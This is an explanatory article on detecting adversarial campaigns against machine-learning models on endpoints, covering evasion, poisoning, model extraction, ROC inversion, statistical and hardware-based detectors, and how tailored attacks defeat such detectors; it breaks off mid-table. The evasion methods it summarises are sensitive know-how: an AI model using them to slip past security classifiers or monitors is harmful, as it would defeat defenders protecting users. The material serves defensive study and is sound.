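# Detecting adversarial campaigns against machine-learning models on endpoint devices

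## Machine-learning models on devices and how they are attacked

An endpoint is a device at the edge of a network that a person or a machine uses directly, such as a laptop, a phone or an industrial controller. Many endpoints now run machine-learning models, which are programs whose rules come from training examples rather than from a programmer. Some of these models are meant to keep attackers out, such as malware scanners, and others do ordinary work that an attacker may want to disrupt. The attacker's basic tool against both kinds is the adversarial input, which is crafted to make the model produce a wrong output.

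Attackers seldom send just one adversarial input. A campaign is a set of related adversarial inputs, spread over time, devices or accounts, that serves one attack on a model. The early inputs may do no harm because the attacker is still probing, which means sending inputs to learn how the model makes decisions. These inputs may resemble one another, receive unusual scores from the model, or arrive in unusual volumes. Defenders build classifiers and statistical monitors to detect these patterns, if possible before the attack succeeds.

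### What runs on endpoints in 2026

Antivirus products use machine-learning models to score files and running programs for signs of malware, and phishing filters score web pages and mail in a similar way. Phones recognise their owner's face. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences for AI on phones, also lists apps that repair images, answer questions about a text or tell speakers apart in a recording, all without a constant connection. Phone makers now build dedicated chips for this work, and small language models have since been made for phones, including the E2B and E4B variants of Google's Gemma 4. The newest systems are agents, language models that can also act by calling apps, sensors and system services. An agent's model may run on the phone, in the cloud or partly in each. Huang and colleagues found that security research has not kept up with these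 developments and still deals mostly with image classification.

In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of systems, including cars that detect pedestrians, wearables and language models that run inside a browser. They screened 260 publications from 2019 to 2025 and kept 61, of which 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. Six of the attack papers concern adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers do. Twenty-seven of the defence papers present ways to protect the model as intellectual property.

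That zero partly reflects the review's scope, which excluded systems that use AI to detect intrusions and work that runs wholly on servers, where a good part of campaign detection happens. The gap still seems real for the device itself, because researchers have put far more effort into hiding models than into detecting attacks on them.

### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the known attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

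Evasion happens after a model is deployed. The attacker changes an input slightly so that the model makes a different prediction. If the input is malware, the altered file must also still do its damage.

Poisoning happens during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, which builds errors into the finished model. Security vendors are exposed to poisoning because they train on data from outside. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 white paper by Chistyakov and Andreev of the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes clean files that someone had altered to include malware features and submitted to shared threat databases. When one scanner mislabels such a file as malicious, other vendors copy the label, and false alarms spread around the world. Attackers have also targeted telemetry, the reports that devices send to the vendor about what they observed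 and decided. The abstract of *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, a Microsoft talk at Black Hat in 2018, mentions fake telemetry meant to make malware look benign.

In model extraction, the attacker recovers information about the model, such as its architecture or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as a privacy attack because the leaked information is confidential. Within a campaign, extraction is more often preparation for other attacks. An attacker with a surrogate model, a copy or imitation of the target, can work on it unseen. When the target runs on a device, the attacker can sometimes copy the model file directly from an app.

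The difficulty of the three attacks depends on what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may have only query access, which means submitting an input and receiving either a bare label or a label with a confidence value. Grey-box attacks lie in between. An attacker may know, for example, which features of a file the model uses but not how it weighs them. Even a bare label can be enough for an attack. According to the Black Hat abstract, researchers completely changed the predictions of deep-learning malware classifiers while seeing only the output label.

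Opinions differ on how realistic full access is, mostly depending on where the model runs. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) treats white-box attacks as unrealistic against network intrusion detection, because outsiders cannot inspect a deployed detector's internals. That is reasonable for a detector inside a company's network, but it does not apply to a model that the vendor ships to every customer. Huang and colleagues come close to the opposite view for phones. They consider access to the model file often more practical for an attacker than control over the inputs, since the phone's user normally decides what the camera points at.

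With malware, the attacker writes the file that the model examines, so a malware classifier on a laptop can face an opponent who controls the input and also has a copy of the model. Having a copy does not guarantee a working attack. Huang and colleagues stress that developers may encrypt the model or use a custom format, and that an attacker who gets past these protections must still deliver the crafted input to someone else's device.

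### Scores, thresholds and error rates

For a file x, a malware classifier usually computes a decision score s(x), a single number that often lies between 0 and 1. The software flags x when s(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold.

The slides of the Microsoft talk by Parikh, Stewart and Treit show real scores for one file. A model that uses fuzzy hashes (fingerprints that stay similar when files are similar) scored it 0.07, and a model built on attributes from human researchers scored it 0.99. A final model that combines the others scored it 0.91, which counted as malware.

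Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files with s(x) ≥ t, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files with s(x) ≥ t. The example below uses invented counts for a scanner that checks 1,000 malicious files and 100,000 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Malicious files flagged | Clean files flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are right |
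|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 2,000 | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 800 | 100 | 80% | 0.1% | 89% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 loses 150 correct detections but avoids 1,900 false alarms. The better setting depends on how much harm each type of error does, and users will soon uninstall a scanner that blocks working programs.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The table supplies two of its points. Random guessing produces the diagonal, and a perfect classifier reaches the top left corner. People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn malicious file scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, with ties counting half. But security vendors work at the extreme left edge of the curve, where false positive rates are lowest,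 and two classifiers with the same area can perform very differently there.

Parikh and colleagues give the example of a model whose scores above 0.90 correspond to a false positive rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million. According to their slides, Microsoft handles about 2.3 billion queries a day. If that one model had judged every query, and nearly all of them had been harmless, it would have raised about 2,300 false alarms a day.

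The curve also doesn't show how common attacks are. If the threshold stays at 0.9 but there are only 100 malicious files among the 100,000 clean ones, the scanner catches 80 of them and still flags 100 clean files. Most of its alarms are then wrong, although its detection and false-positive rates haven't changed. This is a concern for detecting campaigns, which are presumably much rarer than infected files.

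Measured rates can also be misleading. Parikh and colleagues tested a combined model on an hour of live data, with 762,271 malicious cases and 8,034,653 clean ones, and at first found a true positive rate of 92.2% at a false positive rate of 0.26%. But some of the model's features leaked the answer because they correlated directly with the training labels. After they removed the known leaks, the true positive rate on the same data fell to 82.0% and the false positive rate rose to 0.37%.

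In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to push a file's score s(x) below the threshold t. An attacker who can read the score learns after each change whether the file has moved closer to the threshold. One who sees only labels has to use trial and error to find changes that cross it, which usually takes more queries and so gives a monitor more data.

### On the device or in the cloud

A vendor can ship the model to the endpoint or keep it on a server that endpoints query. Both 2026 reviews give similar reasons for shipping it: personal data stay on the device, answers arrive without a round trip to a server, and the model works offline. But the device's memory, battery and processor limit the model's size, and the vendor loses physical control of the model.

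In their slides, Parikh and colleagues briefly compare security models that run on the device (client models) with those that run in the cloud. Client models can protect a device while it is disconnected, but they are open to "silent adversarial brute force attacks", in which an attacker tries variant after variant until one passes. An attacker can do this for weeks on a private, offline machine without the vendor knowing. Cloud models put almost no load on the client and allow "no private brute forcing", since every attempt is a query to the vendor's server.

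Chistyakov and Andreev go further and argue for keeping models off client products altogether. They point to the Cylance bypass of July 2019, in which researchers analysed the code of an endpoint protection product and found that malware containing text strings from a popular online game escaped detection. In Kaspersky's own Android scanner, an agent on the phone collects the features of a new app and sends them to a model in the cloud, which returns a verdict. Elsewhere the company keeps the model in its laboratory and ships only the short fingerprints the model produces, each of which matches a whole family of malicious files. An attacker who works out one fingerprint can evade it, but the laboratory model then generates another.

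This is a sensible design, though a phone without a connection can't get a verdict from a cloud model. The white paper is also a vendor's case for its own architecture, and it gives no measurement to support its claim that brute-forcing the cloud model "would be easily detected". A cloud model makes probing visible in principle, but it is harder to pick out the probing from billions of harmless queries.

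A vendor that ships models to devices can still make attackers' private experiments less useful. Microsoft built monotonic classifiers into its Defender antivirus. Adding features to a file can never lower the malicious score these classifiers give it, so padding malware with harmless-looking content doesn't help an attacker evade them. Microsoft reported that, on about 200,000 devices a month, one of these classifiers blocked malware that its other protections missed. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or rewrite features.

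### Where a monitor can sit

The choice between device and cloud affects detection because a monitor can record only what passes through it. Parikh and colleagues advise vendors to set up monitors that "alert on potential tampering" after deploying a model. These monitors can run on the device, at the vendor's backend or at a hosted model.

A monitor on the device can record more about that machine than a monitor elsewhere can. Even offline, it can log every input to the local model, the exact score, the program that supplied the input and what that program did next. It has no data from other machines, so if a campaign sends one input to each of a thousand laptops, it cannot connect those events. Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn that limited resources may weaken or rule out intrusion detection on small devices. An attacker who owns the machine also controls the monitor. Huang and colleagues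 note that attackers can reverse engineer, repackage or instrument the checks that apps use to protect their models. Monitors are vulnerable to the same techniques.

The vendor's backend collects telemetry from the fleet, which is every device running that vendor's model. A monitor there can detect that the same unusual file has appeared at forty companies since morning, or that scores just under the threshold have become more common. However, it works from summaries, because devices may send only a file's fingerprint and the model's verdict. They keep the file itself partly to protect the privacy that led the vendor to run the model locally. The monitor also receives no data from disconnected devices and may receive false reports from compromised ones.

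A hosted model runs on a server and answers queries, so a monitor can record each query in full, along with the account that sent it, the time and the answer. No other monitoring position gives such a complete record of probing, because the attacker cannot get an answer without leaving an entry. However, the record covers only what the client sends, and Kaspersky's Android scanner sends a set of features rather than the app itself. An attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts. An attacker who does the trial and error on a surrogate model, a copy of the hosted one, may appear in the log only once, with the input that works, because queries to the copy never reach the server.

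## What counts as a campaign, and why single inputs are hard to judge

In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) at the security company Symantec argued that defenders should look for campaigns instead of trying to judge crafted inputs one by one. They called lone adversarial inputs, which leave only a single event in a vendor's log, "statistically invisible one-offs."

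### A definition with a threshold

*Machine learning adversarial campaign mitigation on a computing device*, a US patent granted in January 2023, covers the same method. Under its definition, a campaign "involves multiple attacks over a period of time", and defenders recognise it by comparing their measurements with a statistical threshold set in advance.

A vendor needs more than one adversarial input to detect an attack by counting uncertain scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a malware scanner's ordinary scores are uncertain, meaning they fall near the line between clean and malicious. In 10,000 scans, the vendor should expect about 200 uncertain scores, and chance will typically move that count by about 14 in either direction (one standard deviation). One adversarial input with an uncertain score raises the expected count to 201, too small a change to notice. A hundred such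 inputs raise it to 300, about seven standard deviations above normal.

The patent gives a cruder example, in which the defender may assume manipulation if the last 10,000 consecutive scores were uncertain. An attacker could defeat that rule without trying, because one confident score for an ordinary file breaks the run. The patent also covers a more useful version, in which the defender compares the rate of uncertain scores over some period with the historical rate.

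These statistics describe the trace that a campaign leaves but not its purpose, even though the inputs are related because they all serve one attack on a model. Echauz and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure intent from an input. They compare it to working out from the numbers whether the person who made the input was left-handed. So a defender needs both parts of the definition. The defender can use the statistical threshold to decide when to investigate, and may then learn from the investigation whether someone was attacking the model.

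### Errors, drift and outbreaks

Every useful model makes some mistakes without help from an attacker. The 2023 patent calls these errors "unforced", as opposed to those an attacker forces. Echauz and colleagues group both kinds together, calling any input that the model misclassifies "turbid" and any input that it classifies correctly "clear". A plainer name for turbid input is hard input.

Drift is a change in the ordinary inputs a model receives after training. For instance, if software makers adopt a new packaging tool, clean files may start to resemble malware and raise the scanner's error rate even though nobody is attacking it.

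In an ordinary malware outbreak, many malicious files arrive in a short time, but their authors haven't altered them to fool the model, so the scanner handles each file as well as it did before. Echauz and colleagues point out that the vendor can respond by moving the decision threshold, because the ROC curve doesn't depend on how common malware is. A campaign changes the curve, because malicious files receive scores that malicious files seldom received before. If the people behind an outbreak also adapt their files to evade the scanner, the outbreak is a campaign too.

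| Event | Is someone attacking the model? | What the vendor would typically measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single adversarial input | Yes | One more error among many |
| Natural errors | No | A low and fairly steady error rate |
| Drift | No | A rising error rate as ordinary inputs change |
| Ordinary malware outbreak | No, the computers are the target | More malicious files, with similar error rates for malicious and clean files |
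| Campaign | Yes | An unusual number of related inputs, odd scores or errors |

The vendor can measure an error rate only after learning which verdicts were wrong. According to Echauz and colleagues, learning this takes less than a second when a cloud service already knows the file and can take days when a device is offline.

### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker crafts a file that a scanner wrongly passes, then sends it to a million laptops. This is a campaign even though there is only one distinct input, because all the deliveries serve one attack. Each laptop produces only one error, so whether the vendor notices depends on how its backend counts. A backend that counts scans will record a million scans, while one that stores each distinct file once will record a single new file.

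Suppose a tester working for an attacker submits a million variants of a file, and the scanner correctly flags all but the last. The error rate is one in a million, so an alarm based on errors would not go off. The million trials are still a campaign, because the tester made them all to find one that works. Echauz and colleagues produced their own adversarial malware by trial and error, allowing up to 1,000 attempts per file, so failed attempts can greatly outnumber successes. To detect such a campaign, the vendor needs other evidence, such as similarity between the variants.

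A faulty software update can produce the opposite result. If a vendor's update corrupted one of the model's features, a million machines might start producing uncertain scores the same afternoon. The scores would cross any sensible statistical threshold, but there would be no attacker and so no campaign. The alarm would still be useful because the model is broken, but the response could do harm. The patent lists quarantining the device and blocking its network connections among the possible security actions, and a vendor that did this to a million customers would make its own mistake far worse. Checking recent updates first would take little effort.

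In an authorised test, a company hires people to attack its model, and their inputs can be identical to a criminal's. The monitor should raise an alarm, and the company will want to know whether it did. The monitor has no access to the contract that permits the test, so it makes sense to treat the test as a campaign during detection and to consider the permission when choosing a response.

### The case against overruling the model

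Vendors would still prefer to stop an attack at its first input. Echauz and colleagues argue that a detector for single adversarial inputs will do more harm than good in ordinary use. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adversarial inputs receive the same scores as natural errors, so a detector can't separate them by score.
2. Natural errors and adversarial inputs are both rare in ordinary use, and most inputs with such scores are ones that the model classifies correctly.
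3. A detector that overrules the model at those scores will therefore reverse more right decisions than wrong ones.

Hard inputs also explain why published detectors often look so effective. In a typical experiment, researchers make an adversarial version of each ordinary input and test whether a detector can tell the two groups apart. Every successful adversarial input is hard by definition, but few ordinary ones are, so a detector can do well by recognising hard inputs in general. Once the vendor deploys the detector, adversarial inputs no longer make up half the data, and it mostly flags ordinary inputs with scores similar to those of adversarial ones.

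Intuitively, if developers could accurately recognise a model's errors while it runs, they would already have used that ability to improve the model.

### A worked example of ROC inversion

Echauz and colleagues work through a case with a single number s, which is both the input and the decision score. It is equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10. The true label depends on s and on some random noise ξ:

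y = sign(s + ξ)

A positive y means malicious and a negative y means clean. The noise follows the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on zero, so the chance that an input is malicious is

P(malicious | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The best rule is to call the input malicious when s is above 0. It is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|s|), which is one half at s = 0 and about 0.7% at s = 5. Averaged over all scores, the error rate is 6.9%, so the model's accuracy is 93%.

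Next they add a detector for hard inputs, designed for conditions in which half of all inputs are hard. Under those conditions, an input with score s is more likely to be hard than clear when |s| is less than 2.597. This threshold comes from the overall error rate. Hard and clear are equally likely when e^|s| equals the ratio of clear to hard inputs in ordinary use, which is 0.9307 / 0.0693, or about 13.4, so |s| is ln(13.4), or about 2.6.

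Whenever a score falls within that distance of zero, the combined system reverses the model's decision. For 10,000 ordinary inputs, the formulas give these expected counts:

| Score | Inputs | Right before reversal | Wrong before reversal | Right after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2.597 of zero | 2,597 | 1,976 | 621 | 621 |
| Farther from zero | 7,403 | 7,331 | 72 | 7,331 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,307 | 693 | 7,952 |

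The detector finds 621 of the 693 errors, or 90%, but it also reverses 1,976 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 93% to 79.5% (Echauz and colleagues print 0.79). They call this ROC inversion because adding the detector moves the system's ROC curve in the wrong direction.

The detector fails here because it assumes that half of all inputs are hard, when only 7% are. With the correct proportion, it would never reverse the model's decisions, because the model is no more likely to be wrong than right at any score. Reversing decisions improves accuracy only if most of the flagged decisions are wrong. The same reversals could help during an attack heavy enough to make half of the inputs hard, so Echauz and colleagues want to detect the campaign before changing any decisions.

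They also tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their neural network was over 99% accurate, and they reduced its task to deciding whether a digit was a 1. Using adversarial images, they estimated that the system should reverse decisions when the score was between −1.6 and 1.6. When they applied this rule to 2,400 ordinary images, the false positive rate rose almost tenfold.

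### Where the argument is weaker

The MNIST test confirms that reversing decisions can do damage, but it offers little support for the premise that adversarial inputs score in the same range as natural errors. The network made only two natural errors on the 2,400 images, too few to show how the scores of natural errors are distributed.

The malware experiment in the same paper counts against a simple version of that premise. Echauz and colleagues altered files until the model misclassified them with an estimated probability above 0.97. None of these 1,036 files had a score between −4 and 4, so all were far from the uncertain region. They chose this kind of attack deliberately, and an attacker could do the same. They explain that an altered image normally has to stay close to the original, which tends to keep its score near the threshold, whereas altered malware only has to keep behaving like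 malware.

A detector still can't rely on the score alone. Natural errors also occur at extreme scores, although less often, and an ordinary model is right about almost all other inputs with such scores. Overruling its most confident decisions would usually do even more harm than overruling its uncertain ones.

The accuracy calculation also counts all errors equally, but in security, a missed malicious file may do far more damage than a false alarm. In the example, 1,299 inputs have scores between −2.597 and 0. The model classifies them all as clean, but 311 are malicious. Flagging the whole group would catch those 311 and raise 988 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed file does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. But the vendor could get exactly the same result without a detector of adversarial inputs, by lowering the model's threshold from 0 to −2.597.

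A better objection is that an alarm doesn't have to reverse anything. If analysts reviewed all 2,597 flagged inputs and judged every one correctly, they would correct 621 errors and raise accuracy to 99.3%. Reviewing the same number of inputs at random would correct only about 180. Vendors can't have people review a quarter of their scans, but they might run a slower automatic analysis on a smaller group with the most uncertain scores. The inversion result therefore rules out automatic reversal in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't rule out using detectors to select inputs for closer examination.

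### Detectors that measure the hardware

In the worked example, the detector has only the score that the model already uses. A detector with another source of information might separate an adversarial input from a natural one with the same score. Some researchers look for that information in the chip that runs the model.

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the power consumption of microcontrollers, the small chips found in sensors and appliances. They reasoned that an image altered to pass as a 6 activates a network's neurons differently from a real 6, which changes how much power the chip draws. Before deployment, they record power traces for harmless inputs of each class, choose one as that class's template and calculate how closely the others match it. After deployment, the system compares each new input's trace with the template for the class the model predicted. It then uses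 a statistical test to calculate how likely a harmless input would be to deviate this much, and flags the input if that probability is below one in 100,000.

The tests covered three models on two microcontrollers and used three standard attack algorithms. Out of 318,400 harmless and adversarial inputs, the system missed 40 adversarial ones and raised no false alarms. The reported detection rate of 99.984% implies that about 250,000 of the inputs were adversarial and about 68,000 were harmless. With no false alarms in 68,000 cases, the true false positive rate could still be around one in 20,000, but even that would be excellent. If these rates held against every attacker, the premise that a detector can't separate adversarial inputs from natural errors would be false for these devices.

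However, the three algorithms search only for a small change that makes the model err, and don't try to keep the power trace normal. The result therefore applies only to attackers who aren't hiding from this detector. Paul and Zuzak also acknowledge that the system can't distinguish an attack from a model update, a hardware fault or an ageing chip. They sensibly treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

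Measuring power this way requires a resistor in the device's power supply and new baseline measurements for each combination of chip and model. Hardware performance counters are an alternative already built into most modern processors. These registers count events in a program, such as executed instructions and wrongly predicted branches. *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* (2018) describes how someone with administrator rights can read them while a neural network classifies an image, without slowing the program. Most Linux systems can count only six to eight kinds of event at once.

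Chip designers can also build counters specifically for AI. *BARE-AI* (2026) adds them to an AI accelerator, a chip made for running neural networks. The counters record measures such as how many of the network's neurons are inactive, and a small neural network checks the readings for signs of a bit-flip attack, in which someone corrupts the stored model. The method is useful for checking whether a device is still running the model its vendor shipped, but it is not evidence that counters can identify crafted inputs.

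Attackers can manipulate counter readings as well. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes a 2019 attack on malware detectors that relied on the processor's hardware counters rather than on the file. The attackers built an imitation of the detector, then changed the pattern of hardware events so that the detector misclassified the program.

### Attackers who know about the detector

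The best-known evidence on this problem comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. It considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has no copy of the trained detector.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. When Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack to each detector, all ten failed to provide useful protection. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

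*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the ten, a classifier trained with an extra class for adversarial inputs. In Carlini and Wagner's test on handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time and only had to alter the images about 10% more than before.

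Another detector also failed, even though it examined the activity of a network's inner layers and so had much more information than the final score. It caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless images. The tailored attack evaded it completely, with changes that people still couldn't notice.

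Some apparent signs of an attack turned out to be artifacts of the dataset. One detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the MNIST images, which are almost always completely black until an attack changes them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid it on MNIST by leaving the borders unchanged.

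The study is limited as evidence about endpoints because it covers only images and its most powerful attacker has full access to the model and the detector. That access is a reasonable assumption if the vendor ships both to customers, but less so if the detector stays on a server. Still, hiding the detector may not help much. Against the additional-class defence, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker only a similar model trained on different data, and 98% of the attacks still worked. They judged each finished image by itself, so we can't tell from their results whether a vendor could have noticed the attempts that led up to it.

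### Why better detection implies better classification

Carlini and Wagner broke particular detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a general result that explains why such detectors are so difficult to build.

Suppose a detector can either label an input or reject it. Tramèr calls it robust at distance ε around an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε of x, either rejects that version or still labels it correctly. From such a detector, he constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

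1. Take an altered input z that lies within ε/2 of the original x, and run the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects z, search everything within ε/2 of z for an input that the detector accepts. The search can always succeed, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it.
3. Use the label of whatever input the search finds. That input is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so it lies within ε of x. The detector is robust there and has accepted it, so the label must be correct.

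The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. Both constructions require a search that is impractical for a neural network.

They are useful for checking published claims. One detector that Tramèr examined made errors on 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, missed up to 19% of attacks at distance 4 and wrongly rejected up to 20% of harmless images. Even if those failures never overlapped, the system would be right at least 56% of the time. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with 56% accuracy under attacks at distance 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. He examined 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time.

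He thinks the main reason is that most of the researchers tested a few fixed attacks and assumed their detectors would stop all others. Systems with mathematically proven guarantees, which don't depend on the choice of test attacks, fit the theorem much better. A classifier with such a guarantee reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of a certain size, and a detector with one reached 37% for changes twice as large.

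The check also raises doubts about the power measurements of Paul and Zuzak. Two of their attack algorithms changed each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. If their system caught every possible attack of that size as reliably as the ones they tried, a classifier would exist that handles changes of 0.05 almost as well as the original model handles unaltered images. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right on only 44% of CIFAR-10 images under attacks of nearly that size, though robust classifiers may have improved since then. Tramèr notes that his result extends to detectors with random behaviour, so noise in the power trace doesn't remove the doubt. An attacker who took power consumption into account would probably succeed far more often than 40 times in 250,000.

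The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector is broken. A classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust than today's practical ones. Tramèr doubts it, because robustness so far seems limited by the amount of training data rather than by computing power, but he leaves the question open. His proof also requires a distance measure in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual way of measuring adversarial patches (conspicuous stickers or blocks of altered pixels) doesn't satisfy this condition. For malware, the theorem applies to any proper distance, but robustness to small changes gives less protection when an attacker can add large amounts of data to a file without changing what the file does.

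The theorem's most important limit for campaigns is that it covers only detectors that evaluate each input separately. A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier inputs, so it may accept a file on Monday and reject the same file on Tuesday after receiving 500 variants of it. Tramèr's construction requires the detector's output for each input to stay the same, so it doesn't apply to stateful detectors.

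### Testing inputs in groups

Grosse and colleagues also propose an early method for judging many inputs together. They expect adversarial inputs as a group to follow a different statistical distribution from the model's training data, even if no single input looks suspicious. Their test measures how far the distribution of a batch of inputs is from that of ordinary data, then estimates the probability that chance alone would produce such a large difference. It raises an alarm if that probability is below 5%.

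They tried the test on handwritten digits, medical data and 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. They ran it 200 times for each batch size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs raised an alarm. A batch of 50 adversarial inputs was enough in most cases. The test detected the most conspicuous attack with only 10 inputs but needed 100 for a subtler one. It missed one attack on digits, which changed about one pixel per image, even with 500 inputs. Sorting the inputs by the label the model gave them often reduced the number required, in one Android case from 50 to 10.

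These numbers are encouraging for a vendor that receives thousands of related files, but they come from favourable conditions. The suspicious batches consisted entirely of adversarial inputs, whereas a real campaign arrives mixed with ordinary traffic. The test also flagged about one harmless batch in twenty. Grosse and colleagues didn't check whether the altered Android malware would still work. As they acknowledge, the test can detect that a batch contains an attack but can't identify which inputs belong to it.

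Carlini and Wagner then repeated the test with their stronger attack. The test failed to detect a batch of 100 adversarial digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 adversarial images, the entire test set. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs without significant modification. Grosse and colleagues added a note to their paper conceding that such attacks defeat their approach, although they take more computation.

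This is strong evidence against comparing the raw contents of inputs in this way, and larger batches alone clearly don't fix the problem. But Carlini and Wagner made each adversarial image from a different original, so the images in a batch were not particularly related. When an attacker submits hundreds of variants of one file, the inputs are related, and Grosse's test ignores that relationship. The test also ignores the model's decision scores. Echauz and colleagues studied these scores because the model reduces every input to a score, and any confusion about the input's class arises there.

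## Detecting a campaign from the model's decision scores

Echauz and colleagues propose two ways to monitor decision scores. At the vendor's backend, a monitor compares the scores of files the vendor already knows to be clean or malicious. On the device, which usually has no true labels, a monitor counts how often scores fall near the threshold. When either monitor detects a campaign, the vendor sends the device a small correction that reverses some of the model's decisions until the campaign ends.

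### Comparing clean and malicious scores

The backend sorts recent scores by true label and makes a histogram for each class. It smooths each histogram by placing a small bell curve over every score and averaging them, a technique called kernel density estimation. For n clean files with scores s₁ to sₙ, the smoothed curve is

p0(s) = (1/n) × Σ (1/B) × K((s − sᵢ)/B)

where K is the standard bell curve and B, the bandwidth, sets its width. The malicious files produce a second curve, p1(s), in the same way.

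Normally, most clean files have low scores and most malicious files have high ones, so the two curves cross once, near the threshold. If an attacker sends many malicious files with low scores, p1 may rise above p0 in a region where clean files used to be more common, and the curves cross again. The patent *Machine learning adversarial campaign mitigation on a computing device* treats two or more crossings as a sign of a campaign.

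Crossings also depend on the smoothing bandwidth. If it is narrow, a few files can produce a bump that crosses the other curve by chance, especially at extreme scores, where there is little data. Echauz and colleagues don't report how often this test raises false alarms, so a vendor would have to measure the rate on its own past data.

The backend can also look for a dent in the ROC curve, which Echauz and colleagues call "pinch-down". When the vendor lowers the threshold slightly past a score s, the true positive rate grows in proportion to p1(s) and the false positive rate in proportion to p0(s), so the slope of the ROC curve at that point is p1(s) / p0(s). Normally the slope falls steadily from left to right. If p1 and p0 cross more than once, the slope can fall below 1 and then rise above it again, which bends the ROC curve inward.

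### Why the dent appears when half the inputs are hard

The worked example from the discussion of ROC inversion also shows how a dent forms. In that example, scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the model classifies every input scoring above 0 as malicious. It normally misclassifies 6.9% of the inputs in each class.

Suppose a campaign makes half of the inputs in each class hard, and the hard inputs have the same spread of scores as natural errors.

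1. In ordinary use, the clean curve is p0(s) = 1 / (10(1 + e^s)) and the malicious curve is p1(s) = 1 / (10(1 + e^(−s))).
2. Clean inputs with scores above 0 are the hard ones. Their share of all clean inputs has to grow from 6.9% to 50%, so that part of p0 is multiplied by about 7.2. The part below 0 shrinks from 93.1% to 50%, which multiplies it by about 0.54.
3. The malicious curve changes in the opposite way. The part below 0 grows 7.2 times and the part above 0 shrinks.
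4. Just above 0, clean inputs are now 13.4 times as dense as malicious ones, and just below 0 the reverse is true. The curves cross at −2.6, 0 and 2.6.

At the original threshold, half of the malicious inputs and half of the clean inputs score above 0. The model does no better than a coin toss. The formulas give these points on the two ROC curves:

| Threshold | True positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, ordinary | True positive rate, campaign | False positive rate, campaign |
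|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 1.3% | 42.3% | 9.2% |
| 0 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −2 | 98.7% | 21.3% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| −4 | 99.8% | 40.2% | 98.7% | 67.9% |

During the campaign, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 catches only another 8% of the malicious inputs but wrongly flags another 41% of the clean ones. Lowering it further, from 0 to −2, flags a larger additional share of the malicious inputs than of the clean ones.

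Most malware authors want their files to pass and don't try to cause false alarms. Echauz and colleagues also consider a campaign in which 62.5% of malicious inputs are hard while clean inputs behave as usual. At the original threshold, the true positive rate is 37.5% and the false positive rate is still 6.9%, so the dent in the ROC curve is further left and doesn't reach the diagonal.

### Reversing the decisions that are usually wrong

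The repair replaces each score with the probability that a file with that score is malicious, if clean and malicious files are equally common:

posterior(s) = p1(s) / (p0(s) + p1(s))

The model then classifies a file as malicious when the posterior is above 0.5. In the worked example, where half of the inputs are hard, this rule reverses four of the six decisions below.

| Score | Original decision | p0(s) | p1(s) | Posterior | Repaired decision |
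|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | Clean | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.20 | Clean |
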